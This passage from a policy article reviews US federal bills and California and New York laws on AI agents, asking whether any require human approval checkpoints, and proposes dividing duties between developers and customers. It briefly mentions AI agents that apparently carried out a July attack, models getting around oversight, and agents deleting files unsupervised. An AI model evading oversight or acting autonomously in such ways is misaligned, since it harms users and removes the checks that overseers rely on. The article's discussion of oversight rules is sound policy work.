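| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order it | Shutdown |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | National standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents on an organisation's network | Monitoring and cutting off access |
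| AI Agent Accountability Act | Liability for hacking by agents | Left to the company |
| Warner's plan | A federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to act in their users' interests | None specified |
| Sanders–Casar plan | A permanent ban on "superintelligence" | Not applicable |

None of these proposals, as described by their sponsors and the press, would require human checkpoints for general-purpose agents. The Stop Rogue AI Act comes closest to regulating how organisations supervise agents, but it covers monitoring and the ability to cut an agent off, not human checkpoints. It would also work through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidelines are usually voluntary. A duty to act in the user's interests might lead courts to expect an agent to confirm a large purchase, but only after somebody sues.

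The current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The framework must cover risks from models that developers use internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

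The act mentions human supervision only in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight" and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The act therefore requires developers to plan for the harm an unsupervised model could do, but it doesn't require them to supervise the model.

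New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't require checkpoints either.

Another California law bars a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This makes liability more effective, because otherwise the companies that supervised their agents least would have the best excuse. Duball reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face attack, separate from the state's lawsuit, also argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI.

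California's privacy rules on automated decisions come closest to rewarding a human checkpoint. From January 2027, a business that uses technology to replace human judgment in significant decisions, such as those on loans or jobs, must tell the people affected and usually let them opt out. A business can avoid these duties by giving a person the authority to change the decision, provided that person understands the output and weighs it with other relevant information. The rules do not cover an agent that rewrites software or deletes files.

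### Rules for developers and rules for customers

Most of these laws and proposals apply to the companies that develop AI. Burnham's warning, Amodei's proposed limit and the White House accord mainly concern what happens inside a few laboratories. Lawmakers have given much less attention to the bank, hospital or software company that leaves an agent running over the weekend.

A rule written for customers would work badly in a laboratory. Developers test agents without human help to find out what they can do, so stopping a test for approval at each risky step would change the result. It would be better to require approval for the experiment as a whole, for example by having someone outside the research team approve any test with reduced safeguards and any restart after a serious alarm. OpenAI made decisions of this kind before the July attack, so the approver would also need enough information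 and independence to refuse. Duball cites a New York Times report that, months before the attack, OpenAI's executives had pressed for faster testing and the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity.

Outside evaluators could check whether such approvals are real. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and that Altman promised to match it. A law could make this access permanent, so a company could not withdraw it after a bad report.

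Customers need a different rule because they cannot retrain the model and usually cannot inspect it, but they decide what the agent may access and know which of their files are not backed up. A law could therefore require the developer of an agent product to build in a pause before payments, deletions and permission changes, and to enforce it in the harness. The customer would have to appoint somebody with the knowledge and authority to answer the agent's approval requests. A customer that turned the pause off would become responsible for that choice.

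This division resembles the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched in London on December 4, 2026, with executives from several AI companies present. The National quotes the principle that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles are voluntary and are not meant to shape future regulation. They also don't say how to divide responsibility when one company is both the developer and the user, as OpenAI was in July.
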